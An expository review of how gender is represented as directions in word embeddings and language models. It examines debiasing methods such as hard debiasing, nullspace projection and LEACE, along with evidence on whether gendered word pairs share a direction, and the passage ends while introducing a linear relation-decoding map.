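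Grammatical gender can also hide or exaggerate a stereotype. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) compared career words with family words in four languages. Career words were more strongly associated with male words in English and Dutch, but the difference wasn't significant in German or Spanish. In those two languages, it disappeared when the comparison included only masculine nouns. Male words were more strongly associated with masculine nouns than with careers, even when the nouns named objects.

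Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, separated the two kinds of gender by computing a direction for each. They used fastText embeddings of Spanish and French Wikipedia. The first direction, d, was the main component of the differences between pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre" (woman and man). The second, g, was the direction that best separated about 3,000 masculine nouns from 3,000 feminine ones. It predicted the grammatical gender of other nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so about 15% of the squared length of d lay along g. They subtracted that part:

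s = d - (d · g) g

The result, s, is perpendicular to g and represents the gender of people. In a plot of selected Spanish words, most nouns for things, such as "map" and "spoon", lay near zero along s, while the masculine and feminine forms of each occupation lay on opposite sides. Occupations therefore share a direction with "man" and "woman" that grammar alone doesn't explain.

The masculine and feminine forms were equally far from zero along g, but the feminine forms were further out along s. Zhou and colleagues treat this as bias, but one would also expect it if "abogado" often means a lawyer of either sex while "abogada" always means a woman. They found a similar pattern when they aligned Spanish with English, with "lawyer" closer to "abogado" than to "abogada". But "nurse" was closer to the feminine "enfermera", which using masculine forms for both sexes can't explain.

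A newer experiment applies the same idea to models whose vectors depend on the sentence. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, put about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for things into short neutral sentences. They defined the grammatical direction as the average vector of the masculine nouns minus that of the feminine nouns. They then removed that direction and measured how much of the gender gap remained along a separate direction for the gender of people. Between 1% and 4% of the gap remained for the nouns. For 100 pairs of occupations in each language, between 76% and 92% remained, depending on the model.

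The figure for nouns is less impressive than it looks, because subtracting the difference between two groups' averages makes the averages equal in every direction. The gap therefore has to vanish for the nouns used in the calculation and should nearly vanish for similar ones. The result for occupations is more informative. If "actor" and "actriz" differed only in the way "sol" (sun) and "luna" (moon) do, their gap would have vanished too. Most of it remained, so most of what separates the two forms of an occupation along that direction isn't grammatical agreement.

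Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Directions for grammatical gender, number and tense were often shared across many languages, and switching off only those shared directions reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these concepts to near chance. This is evidence that models can represent grammatical gender consistently across languages, but it doesn't show whether the same directions also represent the gender of people.

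### Abstract words and other scales

If the gender direction extends beyond words for people, it should also order words that have no obvious connection with gender. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) tested this on about 100,000 English words and phrases in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*. They averaged five pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl", to build a gender direction in each of 12 models, ranging from word2vec to a recent OpenAI embedding model. They compared each term's score on this direction with people's ratings of how concrete the term is, from 1 to 5.

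More abstract terms were more male in all 12 models, with an average correlation of -0.174 between masculinity and concreteness. The most female tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most male tenth. To check whether a few topics caused this pattern, Guilbeault and Desikan repeated the comparison within domains from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, and left out all nouns for people. The most abstract third of words was more male than the most concrete third in 33 of 35 domains, and the same was true of phrases in 32 of 33. Among words for communication, for example, "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and female, while "justify" and "vindicate" were abstract and male.

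The pattern is widespread but weak. For single words, the average correlation between concreteness and gender score was only -0.085, so concreteness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in gender scores. Abstractness also doesn't fully explain the pattern, because verbs and adverbs leaned male but adjectives and nouns for events, which are also abstract, didn't.

Guilbeault and Desikan conclude that gender organises concepts far beyond people and social roles. Alternatively, the direction itself may contain some abstractness. "He" and "man" have long served for people in general, so they may occur in more abstract text than "she" and "woman", and averaging five pairs would keep that difference. Images provide evidence that doesn't depend on the direction. In the Google Images results for about 40,000 words, more abstract words had a larger share of male faces, with a correlation of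 -0.22 between that share and concreteness. But this figure includes words whose images show no faces, which were counted as 0% male. Among words with at least one face, the correlation was -0.07. There seems to be a real but small association between men and abstraction.

Either explanation matters for occupations. "Philosopher" is one of the most male occupations in the Google News embedding, and "hairdresser" is one of the most female. Part of that gap could come from philosophy being abstract and hair being concrete, regardless of who does each job in the training text.

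In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) built directions for 17 features in a GloVe embedding, including gender, size, danger and wealth. They projected words from nine categories onto relevant features, such as animals onto size, and compared the results with people's ratings. Across 52 pairs of category and feature, the median correlation between the projections and the ratings was 0.47. The median correlation between one person's ratings and the average of the others' was 0.76.

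Gender was among the features that transferred best across categories. Like danger, it matched people's ratings in every category that Grand and colleagues paired with it, whereas intelligence did so in only some. The highest correlation was 0.94, for first names ordered by gender, which was an easy case because 40 of the 50 names were common male or female ones. The lowest was -0.12, for professions ordered by location, so one direction can fail to order a category that another orders well.

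These directions were useful even though they weren't parallel. Grand and colleagues described each end of a scale with three words, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged the nine possible differences. Each difference had an average cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.095 for the mean of a different feature. The 0.533 figure overstates the agreement, because the nine differences reuse the same six words. If all six words were equally far apart, so that words at the same end were no more alike than words at opposite ends, the figure would still be 2/√22, or about 0.43. The ten gender pairs don't share any words. Their average cosine is 0.5, so each would have a cosine of about 0.67 with the mean of eight others, which makes gender more consistent than a typical feature by this measure.

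## What does removing the gender direction leave behind?

Removing the gender direction leaves much of an embedding's gender information in place. Even when every neutral word has a component of zero along the direction, a classifier can tell with 89% accuracy which words originally leaned male and which leaned female. Some of what remains is gender information that the direction doesn't capture, such as the associations of first names. The rest probably reflects topic. For example, words about sport often lean male, and they stay close together after the direction is removed.

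### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to reduce two kinds of bias while keeping definitional associations, such as the one between "man" and "father". A gender-neutral word has direct bias if it lies closer to one member of a gendered pair than to the other, as when "receptionist" is closer to "she" than to "he". Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that comes from gender, as when "receptionist" is close to "softball" because both are associated with women.

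Their method, hard debiasing, has three steps. The first, identify, computes the gender direction g from the ten pairs. The second, neutralise, subtracts each neutral word's component along g and scales the result back to length 1:

w′ = (w - (w · g) g) / |w - (w · g) g|

The third step, equalise, takes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" and makes the two words identical except along g. If ν is the midpoint of the pair without its component along g, the new vectors are

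ν + √(1 - |ν|²) g and ν - √(1 - |ν|²) g

Every neutral word is then equally far from both words in a pair. "Babysit", for example, can be closer to "grandmother" and "grandfather" than to "gal" and "guy", but not closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". However, "grandfather" loses the legal sense that "grandmother" lacks, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also offer a softer version that reduces such differences without removing them.

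After this step, the two words in every equalised pair differ by an exact multiple of g. The algorithm has made these differences parallel, so their alignment is no longer evidence about the text used to train the embedding.

Hard debiasing removes direct bias, as measured along the gender direction g, by construction. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) reports that it also led to a 68% reduction in the number of stereotyped analogies that human judges identified. Some indirect bias disappeared too. Among the five occupations nearest the "softball" end of the line from "football" to "softball", "infielder", "major leaguer" and "investigator" replaced "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress".

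The measure of indirect bias that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to "softball" is the share of two words' similarity that neutralising them removes:

β(w, v) = (w · v - w′ · v′) / (w · v)

Neutralising words that are already neutral changes nothing, so β is zero for every pair of them. The formula therefore can't detect any indirect bias that hard debiasing leaves behind.

### What the geometry predicts

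Suppose "policewoman" minus "policeman" has a cosine of 0.5 with the removed direction, g. The part perpendicular to g has √(1 - 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 of the original length, so removing g from both words leaves 87% of the difference between them. A neutralised word can still lean towards one of the two. If g is (1, 0) and the police difference is (0.5, 0.87), a word at (0, 0.3) has a dot product of 0 with g but 0.26 with the police difference. Equalising would fix this only for pairs on the list.

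A direction averaged from ten such pairs does somewhat better. Its cosine with a new pair is 0.67, as calculated earlier, so removing it leaves 74% of the new pair's length.

Similarities between neutral words change even less. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a component of 0.2 towards the female end of g. The shared gender component contributes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their similarity. Neutralising the words lowers their cosine from 0.5 to 0.48, so they remain neighbours.

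### Recovering gender from neutral words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this prediction on the Google News embedding after hard debiasing and on GN-GloVe. Zhao and colleagues had trained GN-GloVe in 2018 to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, so that users could leave that number out. Gonen and Goldberg excluded definitional words such as "mother" and "queen", which left 26,189 words for Google News and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They labelled each word as male or female by its projection onto "he" minus "she" in the version without debiasing.

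They divided the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without seeing their labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original score.

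| Test | Google News, original | Google News, debiased | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. On WEAT, male and female first names still differed significantly in how close they were to words for career versus family, mathematics versus the arts, and science versus the arts, although the last result was marginal in the hard-debiased embedding (p = 0.047).

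Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it, and that both methods mostly hide the bias. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They consider these remaining associations the greater practical danger, because a program that screens résumés could learn from such words to favour men without using any explicitly gendered word.

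The result is strong evidence against relying on a single direction to remove bias, but weaker evidence that gender has other directions, because the labels came from the removed direction and the tests used the words with the most extreme scores. The female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which have more to do with women's bodies than with stereotypes, and the male words included "rookie" and "training camp", which are common in sports news. A classifier that had learned to recognise sport could score well without any other representation of gender.

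### A guarantee that covers only the listed pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that removal works perfectly in a restricted sense. Given a list S of word pairs, they call a word unbiased if its entry in the table of co-occurrence statistics that an embedding approximates is the same for both members of every pair. Under their debiasing theorem, every word outside S becomes unbiased if one subtracts its projection onto the span of the pair differences, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding those differences.

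The proof requires two conditions. First, the embedding must reproduce the table exactly, so that a word w has the same entry for x and y when its dot product with the difference between their context vectors is zero. Second, context vectors must be scaled copies of word vectors, so that this dot product is a multiple of w · (x - y), which the projection has set to zero. Real embeddings meet neither condition exactly.

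Even in the ideal case, removing one principal component isn't enough. The differences between ten word pairs can span up to ten dimensions, so a word perpendicular to the first component can still lean towards one member of each pair. One component would be enough only if all ten differences were parallel, which is the claim in question. Ethayarajh and colleagues also advise against scaling word vectors to length 1 first, as hard debiasing does, because the scaled vectors may no longer reproduce the table.

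The guarantee doesn't cover pairs outside the list, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster words by gender. In a later experiment that supports this explanation, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (*Null It Out*, 2020) removed the differences of all ten pairs from a GloVe embedding, and a linear classifier could still identify the original gender lean of words with 80.7% accuracy.

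### Removing more components

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed principal components of the pair differences from GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings, first cumulatively and then one at a time. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. If all the differences had the same length and the same cosine with one another, 48% would correspond to a cosine between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the average of 0.5 for the ten pairs in Google News.

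Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, and removing more had almost no further effect. As more components were removed, WEAT scores changed slowly and irregularly, sometimes rising, and words lost more of their original nearest neighbours. Kresin and colleagues conclude that direct bias lies in a few dimensions, while the associations WEAT measures are spread over many.

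Their description of the method is ambiguous about centring. They say they assume the differences have a mean of zero, which would normally require subtracting the average difference, and this would remove the direction that the pairs share. However, their formula doesn't subtract anything. The results fit the formula better, because a component computed after subtracting the average would be unlikely to account for nearly all the direct bias.

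Some of the findings also follow from the definitions. Kresin and colleagues measure direct bias along a gender direction but don't specify how they compute that direction. If that direction is the first component, removing it must reduce direct bias to zero. The average distance between a word's old and new vectors can only grow as they remove more components. The loss of neighbours and the irregular WEAT scores are more informative, but the experiments don't compare them with the effects of removing random directions.

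### Is the gender subspace curved?

If flat subspaces don't hold all the gender information, gender may lie on a curved surface. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested this in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* using kernel methods, which map word vectors into a space with more dimensions. A flat subspace there can correspond to a curved surface in the original space. They computed the gender subspace in the new space and neutralised all words there.

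Nonlinear methods removed gender no better than the linear method. In the Google News embedding, linear removal lowered the correlation between a profession's original gender score and its number of male neighbours from 0.740 to 0.675, and three nonlinear methods lowered it to 0.675, 0.678 and 0.708. Accuracy at classifying gendered words fell from 97.4% to 70.2% with the linear method and to about 72% with the nonlinear ones. In the GloVe embedding, accuracy was still 91.4% after one of the nonlinear methods.

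Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, though they add that another nonlinear method might work better. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) points out that their test extends a method whose effectiveness was already in doubt. A linear subspace can also span more than one direction. The test supports the narrower conclusion that allowing for curvature doesn't recover what the ten pairs miss.

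### How many directions does gender have?

Ravfogel and colleagues used an algorithm to find the gender directions instead of choosing word pairs. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes every direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier predicts gender better than chance. They applied it to GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words.

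A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds of removal, and to 49.3% after 35. Removing the differences of the ten pairs instead left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the gender subspace has "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Each round can remove up to three directions, because a classifier for three classes has three weight vectors, so the ten rounds may have removed up to 30.

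The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how many directions encode gender, because the classifier may choose a direction that captures only part of the difference. Suppose the average male and female vectors differ by (2, 0), but the classifier separates the words along (1, 1). Removing (1, 1) leaves a difference of (1, -1), so another round is needed. Removing (2, 0) would have made the averages equal in one round.

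In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), removing the difference between the average male and average female word vectors cut a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6% when the data contained only male and female words. Iterative projection took 14 rounds to reach the same level.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also checked whether the extra rounds removed subtler forms of gender. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that 35 rounds raised the correlation between the embedding's word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got an average of 0.478 by removing the difference between the averages and then 34 random directions. Removing only random directions gave 0.447. Removing random directions after the first step also brought two of three WEAT scores about as close to zero as Ravfogel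 and colleagues' full method did, or closer. Most of the extra effect therefore seems to come from having fewer dimensions, and irregular WEAT scores like those that Kresin and colleagues found are not good evidence of further gender directions.

### Why one direction is always enough for a linear classifier

*LEACE* (2023) proves that, for any convex training loss, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average vector. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average vector. If all classes have the same average vector, the classifier gives the same output for each average, so its overall loss can't be lower than that of a constant guess.

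The paper also derives the smallest change that makes the averages equal, called least-squares concept erasure:

r(x) = x - W⁺PW(x - μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors, and W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the direction in which the class averages differ after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes it. A label with two values has only one such direction, so the formula removes at most one.

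This holds no matter how much the gender direction varies between words. Suppose the female word differs from the male one by (1, 0) in every royal pair and by (0, 1) in every occupation pair. If there are equal numbers of each kind of pair and all pairs have the same midpoint, the female and male averages differ by (0.5, 0.5). Removing that direction leaves differences of (0.5, -0.5) in the royal pairs and (-0.5, 0.5) in the occupation pairs. These cancel, so a linear classifier trained on all the words fails, but one trained only on the royal words still separates female from male perfectly. Being able to erase gender by removing one direction is therefore not evidence that gender has only one direction.

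*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the averages. The paper proves that when gender, or any other two-valued attribute, is correlated with something the embedding should keep, erasing the attribute over the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for that thing or leave the attribute readable within groups.

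Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the proportions are reversed for men. On a score that runs from 0 for surgeons to 1 for nurses, women average 0.6 higher than men because of the mix of jobs alone. To make the overall averages equal while keeping this difference between the jobs, erasure has to put women 0.6 below men within each profession. Anyone who knows a person's profession could then use the score to guess their gender. He and colleagues confirmed that such information survives in image embeddings from four models, across 85 pairs of facial attributes. They did not test text, but the proof applies to any vectors.

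An experiment in *LEACE* shows how bias can return this way. A classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, using hidden states from BERT, an early language model. Before erasure, its rate of correctly recognising a profession differed between men and women by 0.198 (root mean square across professions). Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the hidden states with gender erased, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

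### Gender or topic?

There are two plausible explanations for the gender associations that remain after the direction is removed. Gender may have several directions, of which the ten pairs capture only one. Alternatively, neutral words may still carry information about their topics, and topics such as sport or fashion may differ in how often texts about them mention men and women. Both explanations can be true, but they make different predictions.

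Definitional pairs such as "policeman" and "policewoman" offer the cleanest test of whether gender has a second direction, because both words have the same topic. If many pairs shared a second gender direction, it should stand out among their differences after the first is removed. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) reports roughly one important gender direction, with the remaining ones not significantly different from random. This fits the single dominant component that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. The 87% that remains in a pair with a cosine of 0.5 is therefore probably specific to that pair or a few similar ones, rather than a second direction shared by all pairs.

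Professions' neighbours provide evidence that what remains reflects topic. After 35 rounds of iterative projection, the correlation between professions' original gender scores and those of their neighbours was still 0.734, down from 0.852. Removing only the difference between the male and female averages gave almost the same result, 0.745. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of "chemist", which may still have mostly male-leaning neighbours because it is close to other scientific professions. A small neural network could also recover gender with 85% accuracy after 35 rounds. Many separate topic clusters, each with its own gender lean, would produce this pattern, because a network can learn them one by one even if no straight boundary divides them by gender.

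Changing the training text gives the best evidence that topic isn't the whole explanation. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", in a random half of the documents in two collections, one of news and one of Wikipedia articles. They also swapped first names, pairing each of the 2,500 most common male names in US records with a female name that was similarly frequent and similarly specific to one gender. They then trained new word2vec embeddings. Swapping doesn't change the documents' topics, so "rookie" still occurs near "training camp". If topic alone explained the clusters, they should have remained after the swaps.

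Swapping names as well as gendered words reduced the purity of the clusters by an average of 49%. None of the projection methods in the study achieved this, and neither did swapping gendered words without names. Names therefore seem to carry gender associations that a direction built mostly from pronouns and family words misses. However, a 49% fall in purity corresponds to a smaller fall in the share of correctly grouped words. For two clusters of equal size, purity falls from 1 to 0.5 when that share falls from 100% to 89%. Much of the grouping could remain, most likely because of the words' topics.

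A stricter test would train a classifier on debiased words from some topics, such as fashion and cooking, and apply it to words from another, such as sport. If the classifier could identify the sports terms that originally leaned female, removing the gender direction would have left behind a gender signal shared across topics. If it worked only on the topics it was trained on, the remaining information would be mostly about topic.

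## Do gendered word pairs share a direction inside large language models?

Gendered word pairs do share a direction, at least for common words. In LLaMA-2, Meta's open 2023 model, the differences between gendered words share a direction far more than the differences between random words do. But the evidence comes from only 11 word pairs, and the angles between their differences could still be large. In the model's hidden states, other information about each word partly obscures what the pairs have in common. Linear maps that extract gender from occupations also don't seem interchangeable with maps that extract it from people's names.

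### A direction built from output words

Park and colleagues studied unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score possible next tokens. They defined a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender or "king" and "roi" for language. They calculated the concept's direction by averaging the differences between the paired words' vectors, as in much of the work on static embeddings.

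Their method differs in how it measures angles. In the two-number example from earlier, a change of coordinates left the model's predictions intact but cut the cosine between two pair differences from 0.95 to 0.30. To avoid this problem, Park and colleagues replaced the ordinary dot product with

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which measures how much the vocabulary varies in each direction. Using its inverse is equivalent to whitening the space, which means stretching and squeezing it until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, and then taking the ordinary dot product. The result no longer depends on the coordinates. If the four toy words were the whole vocabulary, the cosine would be 0.99 both before and after the change of coordinates.

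Park and colleagues chose this product because they wanted concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular. Gender and language are such concepts, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assumed that knowing a random word's value for one of these concepts reveals little about its value for the other. For example, knowing that a word is French hardly changes the chance that it refers to a woman. These conditions rule out most ways of measuring angles but leave many possible, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among them.

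### Eleven gendered pairs

Researchers tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including verb forms, capital cities, translations and gender. For each word pair, they averaged the vector differences of the concept's other pairs and projected that pair's own difference onto the average. Leaving the pair out matters because a difference tends to align with any average that includes it. For comparison, they also projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs.

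For 26 concepts, including gender, the true pairs had much larger projections than the random ones. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

The gender result comes from 11 word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress". They were taken from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 pairs per relation, but this method works only if both words are single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", for example, so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. Most single-token words are common, so the test provides little evidence about rarer words.

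Even a single token can have several uses. The French word "est" is also the first token of "estuary" and "estrogen", and Park and colleagues say such overlaps add a lot of noise. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique of this line of work, points out that a word pair can also represent several concepts at once. Going from "king" to "queen" changes the gender, but it also changes the first letter from k to q and lowers the rank by one in a deck of cards.

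The comparison with random pairs shows that the alignment is not due to chance, but it doesn't show how close the pairs are to parallel. LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so after whitening, the difference between two random words has a typical length of √(2 × 4,096), or about 91. Its projection onto any fixed direction has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. A projection of 20, the highest value marked on the gender histogram's scale, would be 14 standard deviations from zero, but a difference of typical length with that projection would have a cosine of only 0.22 with the gender direction.

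If all 11 pairs had that cosine with the average of the other ten, any two of them would have a cosine of about 0.09. The real figure could be higher, because related words may be closer together than random ones, which would make the differences between them shorter. The 0.09 can't be compared directly with the average of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues found for the ten pairs in Google News, because they measured it without whitening.

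### Turning "king" into "queen"

Park and colleagues also used the gender direction to change the model's output. They multiplied it by the inverse covariance matrix to get a steering vector, then added this vector to the final hidden state at increasing strengths. For the text "Long live the", the most likely next word was originally "king". At a strength of 0.1 it was "Queen", and from 0.2 upwards it was "queen". At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the five most likely words, which included "lady", "woman" and "women".

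Other sentences changed less neatly. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" was the top word only at strengths of 0.3 and above. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word at full strength was "woman", with "queen" second.

This experiment adds less evidence than it seems to, because a short calculation predicts most of the result. Adding the steering vector with strength α changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by

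α ⟨γ̄, γ(queen) - γ(king)⟩

where γ̄ is the gender direction. The bracket is the projection of the "king" and "queen" difference onto that direction, which is the same kind of quantity that the histogram shows. If the projection is 10, a strength of 0.4 raises the log-odds by 4 and makes the odds about 55 times as high. A positive projection is enough for this, as in the earlier example of "actress" and "waitress".

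The strength of the steering evidence also depends on whether "king" and "queen" helped define the direction. The paper doesn't list the 11 pairs, but this one may well be included, since both words are single tokens and the paper uses them as an example of the concept. It doesn't mention leaving any pair out for the steering experiment. If all 11 differences had the same length and were perpendicular to one another, each would still have a cosine of 1/√11, or about 0.30, with their average. Steering would then favour "queen" over "king" even though the pairs had nothing in common. The leave-one-out test is therefore better evidence for a shared direction.

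Park and colleagues ran the steering experiment on 15 short texts that GPT-4 had written so that "king" should come next. The gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged, so it affected gender without affecting capitalisation. They didn't report the effect on pairs such as "actor" and "actress" in sentences about other subjects.

For measurement, they tested whether concept directions could distinguish text in different languages. As expected, the gender direction, which was only a control, didn't separate French from Spanish. They didn't test whether the gender direction could separate text about women from text about men.

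### The dispute over perpendicular concepts

Park and colleagues found that most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular to one another under their whitened inner product. The main exceptions were related concepts, such as different verb forms. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that their inner product reflects meaning. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product gave a similar pattern, although the word frequency direction overlapped with those of many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the ordinary dot product did not separate the concepts, but the whitened inner product still did.

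Lee and colleagues note that this evidence looked weaker after Golechha and Nandi observed in 2024 that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.016 in LLaMA-2 and 0.022 in Gemma-2B.

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* develops this objection in more detail, based mainly on a later paper about categories such as mammals and animals. In Gemma-2B, the whitened vectors for joy and sadness were close to perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of about 100 unrelated objects gave the same pattern, and so did animal categories when the researchers replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. Near-perpendicular directions for gender and language therefore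 don't show that a model has learned to separate the two concepts.

The objection doesn't explain why gendered pairs align with one another. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would make every pair of token vectors equally far apart. "Queen" minus "king" would then be perpendicular to "woman" minus "man", and the leave-one-out projections would all be zero. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the distances equal, but it still tends to separate words rather than align them. That gendered pairs align after whitening is therefore evidence that they share something.

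### What a testable claim has to specify

Lee and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis can be judged true or false only for a specified model, location in that model, feature and dataset. The usual claim, that models represent some features as directions, is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues instead count a feature as linearly represented if a linear function of the vectors at that location predicts it with an average error below a stated limit. Showing that the model uses the feature also requires an intervention.

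A small change in how a feature is defined can determine whether a linear classifier finds it. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Linear classifiers were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones in the model's hidden states. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. A classifier might similarly fail to find "gender" in a language model because the model represents a narrower distinction, such as whether a word can refer to a man.

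Park and colleagues' result concerns the difference between the male and female forms of 11 word pairs, measured in the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2 7B. A claim about the stereotype attached to "nurse" in a middle layer would need separate evidence, because the location, feature and dataset are all different. So would a claim about a newer model, even if everything else stayed the same.

The layer is especially important because theory and experiments have focused on different ones. The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues apply to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues found that experiments usually detect the clearest linear representations in middle layers. In one study of a 28-layer model, for example, classifiers and steering vectors for features such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues consider the reason for this pattern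 an open problem.

### Interference in the hidden states

A model's hidden states contain much more than a word's meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, give the example of "boat". A model may represent that a boat floats and carries people, but also that the word is English, is in lower case, starts with b and rhymes with "coat". They suspected that this extra information interferes with analogies, and tested the idea in Llama-2 7B.

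Researchers placed the same phrase before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals, and took the hidden state at the end of the word. They then computed analogies such as Athens - Greece + China and checked whether the nearest word was "Beijing". For capital cities, accuracy was 47% with the raw hidden states.

To isolate meaning, Feucht and colleagues used attention heads, the components of a model that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head has a matrix that determines what it extracts from a hidden state and passes on. In earlier work, they had identified some heads that copy the meaning of words and others that copy exact tokens. They added up the matrices of the 80 heads that were best at copying meaning and multiplied every hidden state by the sum. Accuracy for capitals rose to 80%, about as high as when they gave the model five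 examples and asked it for the answer directly.

The same transformation improved accuracy for gendered family words, such as "uncle" and "aunt". It did better than raw hidden states, the heads that copy exact tokens, or the summed matrices of all heads. The phrase used for these words, "Did you talk to her", was the same for male and female words, so it couldn't indicate which was which.

Gendered word pairs can share a gender direction even if the cosine between their differences in raw hidden states is low. Suppose the difference between the two words in every pair consists of a shared gender part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 2, such as a difference in spelling. If the unrelated parts are perpendicular to the gender part and to one another, the cosine between two pair differences is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. A transformation that shrinks each unrelated part to length 0.5 and leaves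 the gender part unchanged raises the cosine to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

Feucht and colleagues chose the heads for how well they copy meaning in general, not for making gendered pairs parallel, so the method doesn't guarantee the improvement for family words. Performance was just as good when they kept only the 256 strongest of the transformation's 4,096 components, so the useful information occupies a small part of the space.

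Tasks that change a word's spelling gave the opposite result. For analogies such as "code" and "coding", Feucht and colleagues report about 30% accuracy with raw hidden states and 80% with the heads that copy exact tokens. The best transformation therefore depends on what the words in a pair have in common. For a pair such as "actor" and "actress", which differ in both meaning and spelling, the two kinds of head might give different results.

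Feucht and colleagues' test was stricter than the usual one because it allowed the input words as answers, but easier because the program chose only from the words in the task, not from the whole vocabulary. The gender questions in the 2013 test come from 23 pairs, which gives only 46 candidates. The accuracy can't be compared directly with the 21% that Nissim and colleagues found for the whole 2013 test in Google News.

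### Reading gender with a linear map

For occupations and first names, which rarely come in gendered pairs, researchers can instead ask a language model for the gender it associates with a word, and study how it gets from the word to the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated this step with a linear map:

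o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the hidden state of the subject, such as "doctor", and o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer, such as "man". The matrix W, averaged over eight examples, describes how small changes in s affect o, and b is a constant vector. The number β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate changes in o.

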